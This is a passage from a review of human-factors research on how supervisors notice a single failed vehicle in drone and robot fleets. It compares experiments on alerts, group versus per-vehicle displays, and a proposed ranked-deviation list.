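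*Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to a later article by Dekker, keeps the concept of situation awareness but attributes its loss to systems rather than people. The Melbourne case, where neither pilot knew about the wind readout on the screen, fits this view quite well. The view shifts attention from the pilots to the connection between them and the display. But an investigator still has to identify which information failed to reach whom, and after that the word "awareness" adds little.

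A researcher could state most of the findings, and repeat the tests, without mentioning awareness or complacency, because the findings describe what people did or said. Pilots took minutes to react to a symbol that had vanished in front of them, and eleven of twenty did not know what the aircraft would do after too steep a climb. People missed more errors when they supervised software of constant rather than varying reliability, but only if they had other work to do. After the expert system failed, some people took longer than others to decide.

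The claim that these people had become complacent is much weaker. It implies that they checked the gauges less often than they should have, but the experiment recorded key presses, not where people were looking. Each missed fault lasted ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught only a third of the faults, and catching 80% would have required a glance every 12.5 seconds. Whether glancing every 30 seconds is careless depends on how much attention the joystick and fuel tasks needed.

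The timing is also more useful to a designer than the label "complacent", which suggests only a reprimand or more training. If the supervisor looks at each drone every 30 seconds and a warning stays on the screen for ten, the obvious change is to keep the warning there until the supervisor acknowledges it.

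## Experiments on noticing one failed vehicle among several

The cockpit experiments measured how people supervise a single machine. Other researchers have given people several vehicles and measured how many problems they noticed and how quickly they responded. An alert about one aircraft worked almost as well when people supervised five aircraft as when they supervised one. When a problem came without an alert, people often responded late or missed it. Few of the researchers made a vehicle fail, though. Most used a substitute, such as another aircraft that flew too close or an icon that jumped on a map, so the results apply to vehicle failures only as far as the substitute resembles a failure.

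### Pilots with one, three and five drones

*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation with active-duty drone pilots who had flown drones for 1,700 hours on average. (The abstract lists 16 pilots and the method section 15, and the statistics are consistent with 15.) Each pilot flew three 40-minute sessions, one with a single simulated Reaper (a large military drone), one with three and one with five. The pilots sent each drone to circle over an area for four or five minutes and then moved it to the next area.

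In each session, the pilot had to steer a drone away from other traffic in six scripted conflicts. None of the drones developed a fault. A card for each drone at the top of the screen showed its heading, altitude and any traffic alert, and each new alert came with a sound. The map showed traffic from the viewpoint of only one drone at a time. If another drone had the conflict, the pilot had to switch the map to that drone before steering it away.

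When one conflict occurred alone, pilots began steering away after 12 to 16 seconds on average, and the number of drones made no significant difference. They did much worse when two drones had conflicts at once. They usually dealt first with the drone already on the map, after about 17 seconds, and took almost 30 seconds to respond to the other drone's conflict. Some did not know about the second conflict until it became urgent and set off another sound.

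Pilots failed to keep the required distance in 3 of 265 conflicts, once with three drones and twice with five. A late response caused only one of these failures. Pilots with one drone had no failures in 86 conflicts, but their true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, so the experiment was too small to show whether a larger fleet makes such failures more likely.

Two other tasks had no alert. After avoiding traffic, the pilot had to send the drone back to its route, but no sound announced that the conflict was over. The pilot also had to move each drone on when it had circled long enough, with only a stopwatch on the drone's card as a reminder.

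| Average | One drone | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a conflict | 12 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Time off course after a conflict | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Extra time spent circling | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Areas completed per session | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

The first row rises mainly because double conflicts happened only with several drones. The third row rises far more. With five drones, each circled an average of three and a half minutes longer than it needed to.

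A drone that circles for too long is a fairly good substitute for a vehicle that works but does the wrong thing. It flies normally where the pilot sent it, and only the elapsed time shows that it should have left. A status line counting completed areas would also have looked good, because the total kept rising as the fleet grew.

The delay does not show whether pilots overlooked the stopwatch or saw it but were too busy to act. Monk and colleagues think that pilots with several drones could not watch the stopwatches closely. Pilots also had little reason to hurry, because extra circling harmed nobody. They might have responded sooner to a drone heading for a crowd, but only if they had looked at it.

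### A moved icon on a busy map

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, measured more directly whether people notice a change. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 26 supervised one aerial and one ground vehicle in five-minute simulated missions. They identified targets in the aircraft's pictures, rerouted the ground vehicle around obstacles and answered radio messages. They also watched a map with icons marking the targets they had already identified. Eight times in each mission, one of these icons jumped two grid squares, and the participant was supposed to press the space bar on noticing it.

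Participants noticed 35% of the jumps that happened while they were working on the aircraft's pictures, but only 13% of those that happened when the ground vehicle had stopped and its status bar was flashing. The 35% is an average across two workloads. The rate fell from 42% when the aircraft found 10 targets per mission to 28% when it found 20.

A sudden movement usually attracts attention, but people often miss it if something else on the screen flashes or moves at the same moment. Psychologists call this change blindness. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment by Durlach in which people detected 79% of the changes to icons on a military map, but only 37% when a window closed at the same time.

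The flash may not explain the whole difference in the 2009 experiment. It was also the signal for participants to switch to the ground vehicle's display, so they may have been looking there when the icon jumped. Either way, an alert about drone 3 can make a fleet supervisor miss a change in drone 7.

In a second experiment, another 16 adults did the same job, but software took over identifying targets halfway through some missions. In one condition, it took over only if the person had caught at most one of the first four jumps, which happened in 60 of 64 missions. People noticed more jumps when the software took over than when they did everything themselves, which suggests that workload was part of the problem.

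People also benefited more from help that depended on their score than from help that always came at the halfway point. Adapting the help to the person can hardly explain this gain, because in those 60 missions they got the same help at the same time as everyone else.

The icons in both experiments marked targets, not vehicles. A target that has jumped looks normal in its new place, so anyone who missed the jump has to remember where the target was before. A drone off its route is easier to notice if the map also shows the planned route, because the gap between the two stays visible. The 13% and 35% are evidence that people who are busy elsewhere on the screen can miss a large, sudden change, but they are poor estimates of how often a supervisor would notice a stray drone.

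### One weak motor among six drones

In *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, Pang and Liu (2020) asked people to identify the faulty vehicle. They paid 50 people two dollars each through Amazon Mechanical Turk to watch videos of six simulated drones flying as a swarm. One drone had a weak motor that limited its speed to 40% or 70% of the maximum and pushed it sideways. After each video, participants said whether there had been a fault and which drones had behaved wrongly.

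In the first scenario, the swarm flew from one inspection area to the next. About half of the volunteers (51%) picked out the group of drones that contained the faulty one, but only 11% identified the drone directly. In the second scenario, the swarm had to divert to a car accident, and 41% found the drone from the abnormal behaviour of the group around it and 17% from its own movement. Picking one of the six drones at random would be right 17% of the time. The volunteers still rated the task as fairly easy, at 3.75 and 3.99 on a scale where 3 meant neutral and 4 meant easy.

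The way the drones flew together made the faulty one hard to find. Each drone kept adjusting its velocity to match the average of its own and its neighbours':

new velocity = (own velocity + sum of neighbours' velocities) / (number of neighbours + 1)

Suppose all six drones are neighbours and the weak motor pushes one of them sideways at 0.6 metres per second. The average sideways speed is then 0.1 metres per second, and the five healthy drones copy it. The weak motor keeps pushing, so each update adds another 0.1 metres per second to every drone's sideways speed. If nothing corrects the swarm, after ten updates the healthy drones are moving sideways at 1 metre per second and the faulty one at 1.6. All six are off course, and the faulty drone is only somewhat worse than the rest.

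In the simulation, a few leader drones also steered towards the target, but in the first scenario the swarm still flew 40 degrees off its planned heading and ended up about 21 metres from the target, in an area only 50 metres wide. Viewers could easily see that something was wrong with the swarm, but not which drone was causing it. Software might do better by comparing each drone with the fleet average, as Epprecht and colleagues did with factory streams. In the invented example, the faulty drone always differs from the average by 0.5 metres per second, however far the swarm drifts.

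A worse fault was not reliably easier to notice. The severity of the motor fault had a significant effect on whether volunteers reported a fault in the second scenario (p = 0.013), but not in the first. The volunteers watched the scenarios one after the other, so they may have learned what to look for by the second. With only 50 volunteers, the test may also have been too weak to detect a modest effect in the first.

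Pang and Liu were mainly interested in a remedy, a control method called Trust-R in which each drone gives less weight to neighbours that people are likely to distrust. With Trust-R, the swarm stayed within 4 degrees of its planned heading and ended within about 3 metres of its target. Volunteers reported a fault less often, and their average trust in the swarm rose from about 2 to about 4 on a five-point scale.

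But the motor was just as weak in these videos. Trust-R kept the mission on course and made the failure harder to notice, as an autopilot does for a drone with a worn motor. The extra trust is reasonable for judging whether the swarm will reach its target, but not for judging whether all six drones are fit to fly again.

One of the six drones had a weak motor in every video, including those with Trust-R. A volunteer who always answered "yes, there was a fault" would have been right every time, so the experiment can't show how often people see faults in a healthy swarm.

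### How much does fleet size matter?

The best evidence that supervisors perform worse with larger fleets comes from studies of pilots. In the NASA simulation, the extra circling grew significantly from one drone to three and again from three to five. In the smaller *FleetScape* study, pilots also lost track of individual drones as the fleet grew.

Having more places to look is probably only part of the reason. If pilots did nothing but check five cards in turn, at five seconds each, they would take 12.5 seconds on average to reach the one showing a problem. With five drones, the extra circling lasted 214 seconds. Pilots must have spent most of that time on other work, such as steering other drones and talking to air traffic control. A larger fleet adds this kind of work as well as more cards to check.

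Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, varied the number of moving robots more widely. Eighteen people aged 18 to 29 sat beside a small arena containing 15 real wheeled robots. Between one and fifteen of the robots moved at random while the rest stood still. Participants pressed a button to make the moving robots turn and keep them from leaving the arena. Each trial lasted one, three or five minutes.

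People rated the task as harder and themselves as more aroused when more robots were moving, but the difference in rated difficulty between 11 and 13 robots, or between 13 and 15, was not significant. Kaduk and colleagues do not report how many robots left the arena, so the ratings don't show whether people coped well with the harder trials or missed many robots at the edge.

*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) compared two ground stations, keeping the number of drones at six. Thirty volunteers with an average age of 23 spent ten minutes on each. In every run, the drones sent 170 requests to check a photograph for a target. The newer station used colour to mark requests that were about to expire and suggested which drone to deal with first. People left about four or five requests unfinished per run with the newer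 station, instead of eight.

This experiment shows how little time a busy supervisor may have to look for a failed drone. A new request came every 3.5 seconds on average, and people using the older station spent 3.2 seconds on each. If they spent all of that time looking at the photograph, they had 0.3 seconds left to check whether all six drones were flying properly. No drone failed and the fleet size never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a failure or whether more drones would make failures harder to notice.

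### Vehicles that stop and vehicles that carry on

Software can usually detect a failed vehicle more easily if it stops than if it keeps moving, because it can raise an alert when a drone that should be moving has not changed position for ten seconds. But a person may overlook one hovering drone among nineteen moving ones. Kaduk and colleagues cite vision research in which people detected moving targets more easily than stationary ones.

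In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 participants, mostly students, guided 20 simulated robots towards a target. They marked hazards on a tablet so that the robots would avoid them. A robot that entered a hazard shut down permanently, and its icon turned light blue. A trapped robot turned yellow, and the participant could free it by swiping beside it.

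*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* covers situation awareness in the same experiment. The experimenters froze each five-minute task twice, hid the screen and asked 14 questions each time. Participants needed to know, among other things, where the shut-down and trapped robots were and how many more the swarm might lose in the next few seconds. A supervisor of a fleet with failed vehicles needs the same information. The main text gives no separate scores for these items, so it does not show how well participants kept track of the robots they had lost.

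People who scored higher on the questions overall also tended to bring the swarm closer to the target. But that measure has a weakness, because it uses the average position of the robots that still work and so excludes lost robots. The table compares tasks in which hazards appeared in scattered places with tasks in which they moved around.

| Median | Scattered hazards | Moving hazards |
|---|---|---|
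| Distance from the working robots' average position to the target | 5.8 m | 6.0 m |
| Robots lost, out of 20 | 3.5 | 7 |

The two kinds of task went equally well when measured by distance, but the moving hazards destroyed twice as many robots. A supervisor who saw only the distance would not know about the extra losses. The participants saw every loss on their tablets, but they could do nothing for a robot that had shut down, so they may have had little reason to keep count.

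A failed vehicle is harder to notice if it keeps moving plausibly. If a fault makes a drone drift off its route by 10 centimetres every second, the drone will be 30 metres off course after five minutes. On a screen where one centimetre represents 100 metres, its icon will be 3 millimetres from where it should be. In the 2009 experiment, people missed most of the icons that jumped by 4 degrees of visual angle, which is about 4 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. Those icons moved suddenly, whereas a slow drift does nothing to attract attention.

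An attacker can make the problem worse by spoofing a drone (sending it false satellite-navigation signals). The drone then miscalculates its position, steers to correct the apparent error and reports that it is on its route. Its icon follows the planned line while the drone flies somewhere else, so watching the map more closely does not help. An attacker who controls the drone's software could also make it falsely report a full battery and a working camera.

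None of the experiments described here included a spoofed, hacked or slowly drifting vehicle. The circling Reapers and the weak motor come closest, but in both, the person could see a sign of the problem. A test with a spoofed drone would need to give supervisors a second source of information, such as the drone's camera picture, and measure how often they compare it with the map.

### What people could see of each vehicle

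None of these six experiments tested whether a summary hides a failure. That would require giving some people only the summary and others the individual readings, then comparing how many failures each group notices.

| Experiment | What people could see | What went wrong | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | A card for every drone, and traffic around one drone at a time | Traffic came too close, or time ran out | Time to respond |
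| Parasuraman and colleagues | An icon for every target | An icon jumped | Share of jumps noticed |
| Pang and Liu | All six drones, on video | One motor was weak | Share of people who found the drone |
| Wattearachchi and colleagues | A coloured icon for every robot | Robots shut down or got trapped | Robots lost, distance to the target |
| Lim and colleagues | Status and pictures for every drone | No vehicle failed | Requests completed, workload |
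| Kaduk and colleagues | The robots themselves | No vehicle failed | Ratings of difficulty and feelings |

In these experiments, people mostly missed things that were in plain view, which is the second of the three ways to miss a failure. The results are therefore evidence that showing every vehicle is not enough. Fifty people could watch six drones directly, but few could identify the faulty one from its own movement. Because the missed information was mostly visible, the results are not evidence that aggregated feedback caused the misses.

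The NASA simulation comes closest to withholding information, because pilots could not see the traffic around a drone until they switched to it. This added only two or three seconds to their response when there was one conflict. The pilots already knew from the card and the sound which drone needed attention. Details that are one click away therefore seem to cause little delay, provided that an alert identifies the vehicle to click on.

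### Students, short sessions and frequent faults

Only the NASA simulation used working drone pilots. Most of the other participants were students, young adults or online volunteers, and few had anything at stake. Experience might help with some of these tasks, since pilots in the cockpit studies who were new to the automation forgot to switch on a mode far more often than experienced ones. But the problem is not limited to beginners, because the NASA pilots had years of experience and still left their drones circling for minutes.

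Beginners' results are also unstable because they are still learning during the experiment. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, participants did each task twice. With scattered hazards, their median distance to the target improved from 7.8 metres to 2.5. With moving hazards, it worsened from 2.4 metres to 9.5. From the first round alone, a researcher would have concluded that moving hazards were easier.

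Problems were also far more common than in ordinary flying. Parasuraman and colleagues moved an icon 96 times per hour of mission time, and the NASA pilots faced nine conflicts an hour. If a real drone failed once in 100 hours of flight, a fleet of 20 would have one failure every five hours. Observing 100 failures would then take 500 hours of supervision, so researchers make problems more frequent in experiments.

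The high failure rate in these experiments probably makes people look more alert than they would be at work. The participants in the 2009 experiment knew that icons would jump, and Pang and Liu asked about a fault after every video. A supervisor who hasn't seen a failure for a month has less reason to look for one. Parasuraman's earlier experiment with gauges is consistent with this, since people missed more faults when the software's performance never changed.

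These six experiments did not test the effect of boredom. Only the NASA one had sessions longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display, and its pilots were busy throughout. But a quiet shift might also help, because the supervisor has time to look at each vehicle properly, as Porat's operators did. Sessions of five or ten minutes can't show which effect would be stronger after four hours.

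A company that flies a fleet every day could measure how quickly a supervisor responds to one drone's failure by occasionally staging a harmless fault, such as a frozen camera picture. It would have to end the test at once if a real fault occurred, because a supervisor dealing with a staged fault on one drone is less likely to notice a real one on another.

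## Experiments comparing displays of individual vehicles and of the group

Most of the people who watched a video of six drones could not pick out the one with the weak motor, so giving every vehicle its own icon may be a poor remedy for summaries that hide failures. Two research teams have compared displays of individual vehicles with displays of only the group, and the group display worked at least as well both times. But people could complete the tasks in both experiments without knowing what any particular robot was doing.

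### Thirty robots on a slow radio link

In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues had 25 people steer 30 simulated robots around an open area to find six coloured targets. Participants had to match each target to one of six regions marked on a paper map. They could stop the swarm or click on a point to send it there. After a click, each robot set off with a large random error in its heading, which it reduced by averaging its heading with those of neighbours within 4 metres. A robot that lost contact with the others could no longer correct its heading this way.

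Each participant did three ten-minute trials in random order, with a different screen in each.

| Bandwidth | What the screen showed | How often robots reported |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The last 21 reports from individual robots, so some robots might be missing | One robot at a time |
| Medium | An ellipse for the swarm's position and spread, a figure for how much the headings differed, and the percentage of robots that sensed each target | Up to four robots every half second |
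| High | The position and heading of every robot | All 30 robots every half second |

The low-bandwidth screen showed individual robots rather than a summary, but so few at a time that people had to wait to see which way the swarm was going.

The robots stayed significantly better connected with the medium and high screens than with the low one. The medium and high screens did not differ significantly, and Nunnally and colleagues conclude that seeing every robot did not help. The medium screen required the robots to exchange more data among themselves, but it needed at most 8 reports a second, compared with 60 for the high screen. A companion paper, *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (2012), reports the same pattern but probably describes the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a second test.

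The result is much weaker as evidence about failures. The published analysis covers how well the robots stayed connected and how many commands people gave, but not the number of targets matched. It also measures connection only within the largest group of robots, because single robots "break away early and often". A robot that strayed off by itself did not lower the score, so the results would not show whether people with the medium screen lost more robots than people with the high one.

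The figure for differing headings would not have shown it clearly either. Suppose 29 robots head north and one heads east. The standard deviation of the 30 headings is then 90° × √29 / 30, or about 16°. It is about the same if every robot is off by a random 16° or so, which is ordinary noise for such a swarm. The supervisor would want to intervene in the first case but not in the second.

### Eight hundred drones or four boxes

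The strongest result in favour of a group display comes from *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020). "Transparency" here means how well an interface helps people understand what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Participants supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones over a city. Each group had to find the best of several sites within 500 metres and move there, then repeat the task from the new site.

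The drones chose a site much as honeybees choose a nest. Scouts reported what they had found and tried to recruit other drones, and a group committed to a site once 30% of its drones favoured it. The person could push a group towards a site, tell it to abandon one, or order it to move once a site had 30% support.

One screen showed all 800 drones as dots, coloured yellow for drones that were exploring, green for those that favoured a site, and blue for those that had committed to a site or were moving to it. Instead of dots, the other screen showed each group as a box with a quarter for each of these four states, and a quarter became brighter as more drones entered that state. On both screens, people could open windows with exact numbers.

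| Average | Every drone shown | Only groups shown |
|---|---|---|
| Situation-awareness questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Decisions for the best site | 75% | 88% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 min | 4.0 min |

Without a person, the software chose the best site about 74% of the time. People who saw every drone raised that rate by only about one percentage point, although they sped up the decisions. People who saw only groups raised it by about 14 points.

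The two experiments were run at different universities with different software, so some of the gap could come from the setting. Each analysis included 28 participants. The two sets of participants did not differ significantly in spatial reasoning, computer use or video game experience, so differences between them are a less likely explanation.

The questions probably account for more of the group screen's advantage. They were about groups and sites, such as which groups were investigating site 3, and the group screen was designed to show that information. People using it also kept more windows open, and 16 of the 24 questions relied on information in those windows, so part of its advantage may come from numbers that people could also have opened on the other screen. Roundtree and colleagues take the heavy use of windows as a sign that the boxes themselves were not clear enough.

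The experimenters did not deliberately make any drones fail, but a few went missing. When a group moved to a new site, some drones stayed behind and may have kept exploring a site that the participant had told the group to abandon. The window for that site then still showed a little support. Some participants repeated the abandon command, although once was enough, and Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the remaining support confused them. If so, these participants noticed a sign of the lost drones but misunderstood it.

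Roundtree and colleagues suggest showing zero support as soon as the person gives the command, and removing lost drones from the display after a while. That may well be right for 200 interchangeable drones, but in a fleet where each drone matters, it would remove a sign that some were missing.

The advantage of the group screen also depends on what the software does. Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, tested each screen with two kinds of software, one that built agreement within each group and a simpler baseline. No combination was best overall. Earlier comparisons also conflict, according to the review by Roundtree and colleagues. Group displays did worse than individual ones when people steered a swarm to a goal and kept it away from certain places, but did as well or better when people judged the structure of a group of animals or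 when bandwidth varied.

*Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* argues for managing the swarm as a whole. It cites simulations in which people managed the state of a swarm significantly better than the states of its members, and other work in which performance dropped once a person controlled more than six or seven objects individually. That limit applies to controlling objects; Porat's operators, who only monitored their aircraft, handled more than twice as many.

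### Acting on the task or on one robot

A supervisor who spots a failed vehicle also needs a way to do something about it, which some displays of individual vehicles don't provide. Wattearachchi and colleagues gave each of their 20 robots an icon but decided against letting people select a single robot, because tapping one in a crowd is hard.

Patel, Xu and Pinciroli (2019), in *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, built a tablet app that lets a user control either the group or a single robot. The tablet's camera shows the real robots and the object they have to push, and the app lays a virtual marker over each. When the user drags the object's marker, the robots work out how to take the object there. The user can also drag a robot's marker to move that robot or have it join the team at another object.

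Ten people aged 20 to 29 each moved an object into a marked area twice. When they could control only robots, up to four of them, they needed a median of 52 actions. When they could use both kinds of control, they needed a median of one action and rated the task as less demanding. Practice may have helped if everyone did the tasks in that order, but it could hardly explain such a large drop.

Participants saw the robots through the same camera in both conditions, so this finding is about controls rather than displays. When they had both controls, at least half of the participants needed only one action, presumably dragging the object, and so never controlled an individual robot. The study therefore shows that controlling the task is efficient, but not how useful it is to also have control of individual robots.

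Patel and colleagues mention replacing failed robots as one purpose of the app, but they did not test this in the user study. They came closest in a separate test with two objects and five robots, where only one robot started at the second object. That robot could not push the object alone, so it waited for help. The first object arrived after a median of 159 seconds, the person stepped in after a median of 172 seconds, and the second object arrived after 363 seconds. The person's job was to reassign robots, so the test shows that the control works but not that a user would notice the problem. The paper describes no alert for a failed robot, and a user would have to spot one through the camera.

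An earlier study by Kolling and others, which Patel and colleagues discuss, found the opposite. Robots had to spread out and forage without losing contact, and direct commands to robots worked better than beacons placed in the surroundings, especially with many robots in cluttered areas. This may be because an object has a single destination, whereas robots spreading out among obstacles can each get stuck in a different place.

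### Summaries with details underneath

A designer can also combine the two kinds of display, with a summary on top and the details of each vehicle underneath. The supervisor will then find a failure only if something on the summary points to the failed vehicle.

Trujillo, Fan and colleagues (2015), at NASA's Langley Research Center, proposed such a screen in *Operator Informational Needs for Multiple Autonomous Small Vehicles*. It is meant for a supervisor who may know a lot about parcel delivery or finding lost hikers but little about flying. A map shows where each vehicle is and where it is going. Beside it, every vehicle has a timeline coloured by alert level, and the supervisor can select a vehicle to see more. When a timeline changes colour, the supervisor can see which vehicle to check.

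The levels depend on what the vehicle can still do, not on which part has failed.

| Colour | What it means |
|---|---|
| Green | The vehicle is working normally |
| Cyan | It will reach its destination, but may be late or miss part of its route |
| Amber | It must turn back or fly straight to its end point now, or it will reach neither |
| Red | It can reach neither and will land as close as possible to one of them |

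An amber line is more useful to a busy supervisor than "motor 3 weak", because it shows how urgent the problem is. The levels suit deliveries better than searches, though. A search drone with a frozen camera can still reach its destination, so by these definitions it would be cyan at most, even though it could not search. A designer would need to add levels for how well a drone does its work. Trujillo and colleagues did not test the screen.

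Van Lochem, Borst and colleagues (2016) at Delft University of Technology used ecological interface design in *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas*. In this method, the designer works out the limits that the job imposes, such as the range of a radio, and draws them on the screen so that the user can see which actions are possible. To find these limits, the designer uses an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the job at several levels, from the mission's purpose down to the physical equipment.

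The tablet map had circles for radio range, shading for the ground each drone covered, and small battery and signal icons on every drone. Ten participants, five staff members with experience of controlling drones and five aerospace students, supervised between three and six simulated drones. To watch an area beyond the 1-kilometre range of the ground station's radio, they had to use some drones as relays. If a relay dropped out, the drones that depended on it also lost contact.

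The range circles helped people plan where to put relays, and many never looked at the signal icons because the circles already showed whether a drone was in range. In 20 of the 60 runs, no drone lost contact or came too close to another. In 7 runs, the penalties for these problems outweighed the points for covering ground.

One of the six scenarios included a failure. A minute into the run, the battery failed on the drone that was the obvious choice for a relay. The display signalled this with the drone's battery icon, which turns from green to red as the battery empties, and with shading that turns red when a drone loses contact. But everyone used the same display, and van Lochem and colleagues do not report how quickly participants noticed the failure, so the scenario can't show whether this display was better than another.

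People found it very difficult to work out when a relay's battery would run out. As they became busier, they lost track of individual batteries and sometimes sent a command to the wrong drone. Each drone had an icon showing its battery level, but not how long the battery would last or what relied on that drone as a relay. A label such as "relay for B and C, 3 minutes left" would have been more useful than an icon of a half-empty battery.

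With six drones, icons and windows already covered parts of the map. People also lacked an overview of all the drones, and some launched drones before deciding what each would do. Van Lochem and colleagues suggest showing a battery level only when the user asks for it or when it is low. That would reduce clutter, but someone choosing a relay still needs to compare the levels of healthy batteries.

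A more recent design from the German Aerospace Center has more levels of summary above the individual vehicles. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a cockpit screen for a fighter pilot who also manages several drones. The top level shows the plan's expected chance of success. The second level has two bars, which show how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and how risky it is. The third has icons for matters such as timing and the risk to the pilot's own drones. These three levels stay on the screen, and the pilot can open two more that go down to the state of a single engine.

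Each icon stands for a property of the whole plan. It is grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one, and the colour prompts the pilot to click. A single drone in trouble changes the icon's colour only if it changes the combined risk to all the drones. Ernst and colleagues do not specify how they combine the risks. If seven drones each have a 2% chance of being lost and the eighth has a 50% chance, the average risk is 8%, which might leave the icon grey, but the highest risk is 50%, which surely should change its colour. The map next to the icons shows the status of each drone, so the pilot could find the problem there, but only by looking for it.

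The researchers have not yet tested the screen with fighter pilots. In earlier simulator studies of the same style of display, airline and drone pilots identified abnormal system states accurately. Those results are encouraging for the colours and icons, but the studies didn't test whether the summary of a plan reveals one faulty drone.

### Redesigning a search screen for twenty drones

Massie, Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *Information Requirements for MCM and ISR Missions*, worked out what supervisors of unmanned vehicles launched from a warship would need to know. They sorted 135 requirements into 15 groups. Seven groups, including vehicle locations and schedules, belong on the screen all the time, and the others only in certain situations. They also want each alert to identify the vehicle it concerns and compare that vehicle's current state with its best possible performance. If the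 supervisor postpones an alarm, the screen should show when it first went off.

Suppose 20 drones each search one of 20 equal strips of land in an hour, and the screen shows only a progress bar. After ten minutes, the camera on drone 7 freezes, but the drone keeps flying. The bar counts all the ground that drones have flown over, so it still reaches 100%. Drone 7 has searched only a sixth of its strip, so the fleet has missed 4.2% of the land, all in one block.

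The bar would be accurate if the software counted only ground for which it had received a new picture. It would then end at 95.8%. This correction would be of little help during the search, because one minute after the camera freezes, the old bar would read 18.33% and the corrected one 18.25%, and both would appear as 18%.

The supervisor therefore also needs a list of the drones that depart most from the plan. The readings have different units, so the software divides each departure by how much that reading normally varies. A drone's score is its highest result, because averaging would lower the score of a drone with a single fault. One minute after the freeze, the list might look like this.

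| Drone | Reading furthest from plan | Planned | Actual | Normal variation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | New pictures in the last minute | 30 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 12 | Distance off route | 0 m | 12 m | 3 m | 4 |
| 3 | Battery | 84% | 78% | 3 points | 2 |

The supervisor clicks on drone 7, sees that its picture has not changed, and sends another drone to search the rest of the strip. The progress bar stays at the top of the screen because the supervisor still needs to know when the search will finish.

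A ranking always puts some drone first, even when nothing is wrong. With three readings from each of 20 drones, the highest score in a healthy fleet is typically about 2.3 by chance, so drone 3 is probably fine. The software could show scores below 3.5 in grey and higher ones in amber. If it checks once a minute, and the readings vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a healthy fleet would produce slightly less than one false amber line an hour.

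A drone that stops reporting has no new readings to score, so the software should move it straight to the top of the list.

In strong wind like Melbourne's, a list of three amber drones would look like three separate faults, so a line above the list should give the number of amber drones and the highest wind speed any drone has met.

The largest departure is not always the most urgent. If drone 12 is drifting towards a power line, it needs attention before drone 7, whose strip can wait a few minutes. A designer could rank drones by the time left to act when the software can calculate it, and by score otherwise.

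Nobody has tested this screen. A supervisor might come to trust the list and stop looking at the map, but the list cannot show an error in the plan itself, such as the wrong centre in Orlando.

### Which tasks suit a group display

Group displays work well when the vehicles are interchangeable and the supervisor gives orders to the whole group. The swarm of 30 robots and the four groups of 200 drones met both conditions. There is a stronger case for group displays when the radio link is slow, because a good summary needs far fewer reports and people steered just as well with it.

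The case against group displays is strongest for tasks that depend on where a particular vehicle is or what it can still do. Experiments support this for steering a swarm around places to avoid. For choosing a relay or replacing a failed drone, the argument rests mainly on logic. The people in Delft needed to know which battery was running out, and they could not have learned that from an average battery level.

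None of these experiments compared how well the two kinds of display help a supervisor notice one failed vehicle. A plain average would probably do worse, because it dilutes the fault. But a screen full of individual icons might not do much better, given how often people overlooked changes in plain view. For a fleet of about twenty dissimilar drones, a summary with a ranked list seems the most sensible choice on present evidence, although the reasons for it are mostly arithmetic. A supervisor of hundreds of identical drones over empty land can probably do without the list.

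## Experiments with alerts and explanations for a single vehicle

A ranked list helps a supervisor only if they look at it. An exception alert, which sounds or appears only when a vehicle departs from its expected behaviour, can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. In the NASA simulation, pilots with five drones responded to such alerts within seconds, but they left drones circling for minutes when no alert sounded. However, alerts are sometimes inaccurate, and experiments with drone pilots show that a poor alert can be worse than none.

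### From a reading to a message

Suppose drone 7 is flying along a straight search strip. To raise an alert, the software needs a description of the expected behaviour, which here is the planned route. It then measures how far the drone has departed from that route and compares the distance with a threshold the designer has set. If the drone normally wanders by about 3 metres, a reasonable threshold might be 15 metres for three seconds in a row. When the drone crosses it, the software sends a message such as "Drone 7: 18 m off route, drifting towards the road".

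Each of these steps can go wrong. If the fleet controller sends drone 7 around a mast but the alert still uses the old route, a correct detour sets off a false alarm. If the plan itself is wrong, as in Orlando, a drone that follows it exactly sets off no alarm. A vague message such as "Drone 7: navigation warning" leaves the supervisor to find out what happened.

*Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) describes a wristband that vibrated when a drone was 10 degrees off course, and again each time the error fell below that limit and then rose past it. A drone wavering between 9 and 11 degrees off course would set it off repeatedly. Engineers often prevent this by adding a second, lower limit, so that the alert can repeat only after the drone has come back to within, say, 6 degrees of its course.

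Gusts can push a healthy drone over the threshold too, and the supervisor then has to decide whether to step in. *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026), one of the few recent studies of that decision, uses a test rig with real drone hardware to examine how disturbances affect supervisors' interventions.

### Compliance and reliance

People depend on an alert in two ways, which the researcher Joachim Meyer named compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting promptly when the alert sounds, and reliance means doing something else instead of checking the readings while it is silent.

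In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed faults should reduce only reliance. If an alert often gives false alarms but never misses a fault, the supervisor should check each alarm before acting on it but can ignore the gauges between alarms. If it never gives false alarms but misses many faults, the supervisor should act on every alarm at once and keep watching the gauges between alarms.

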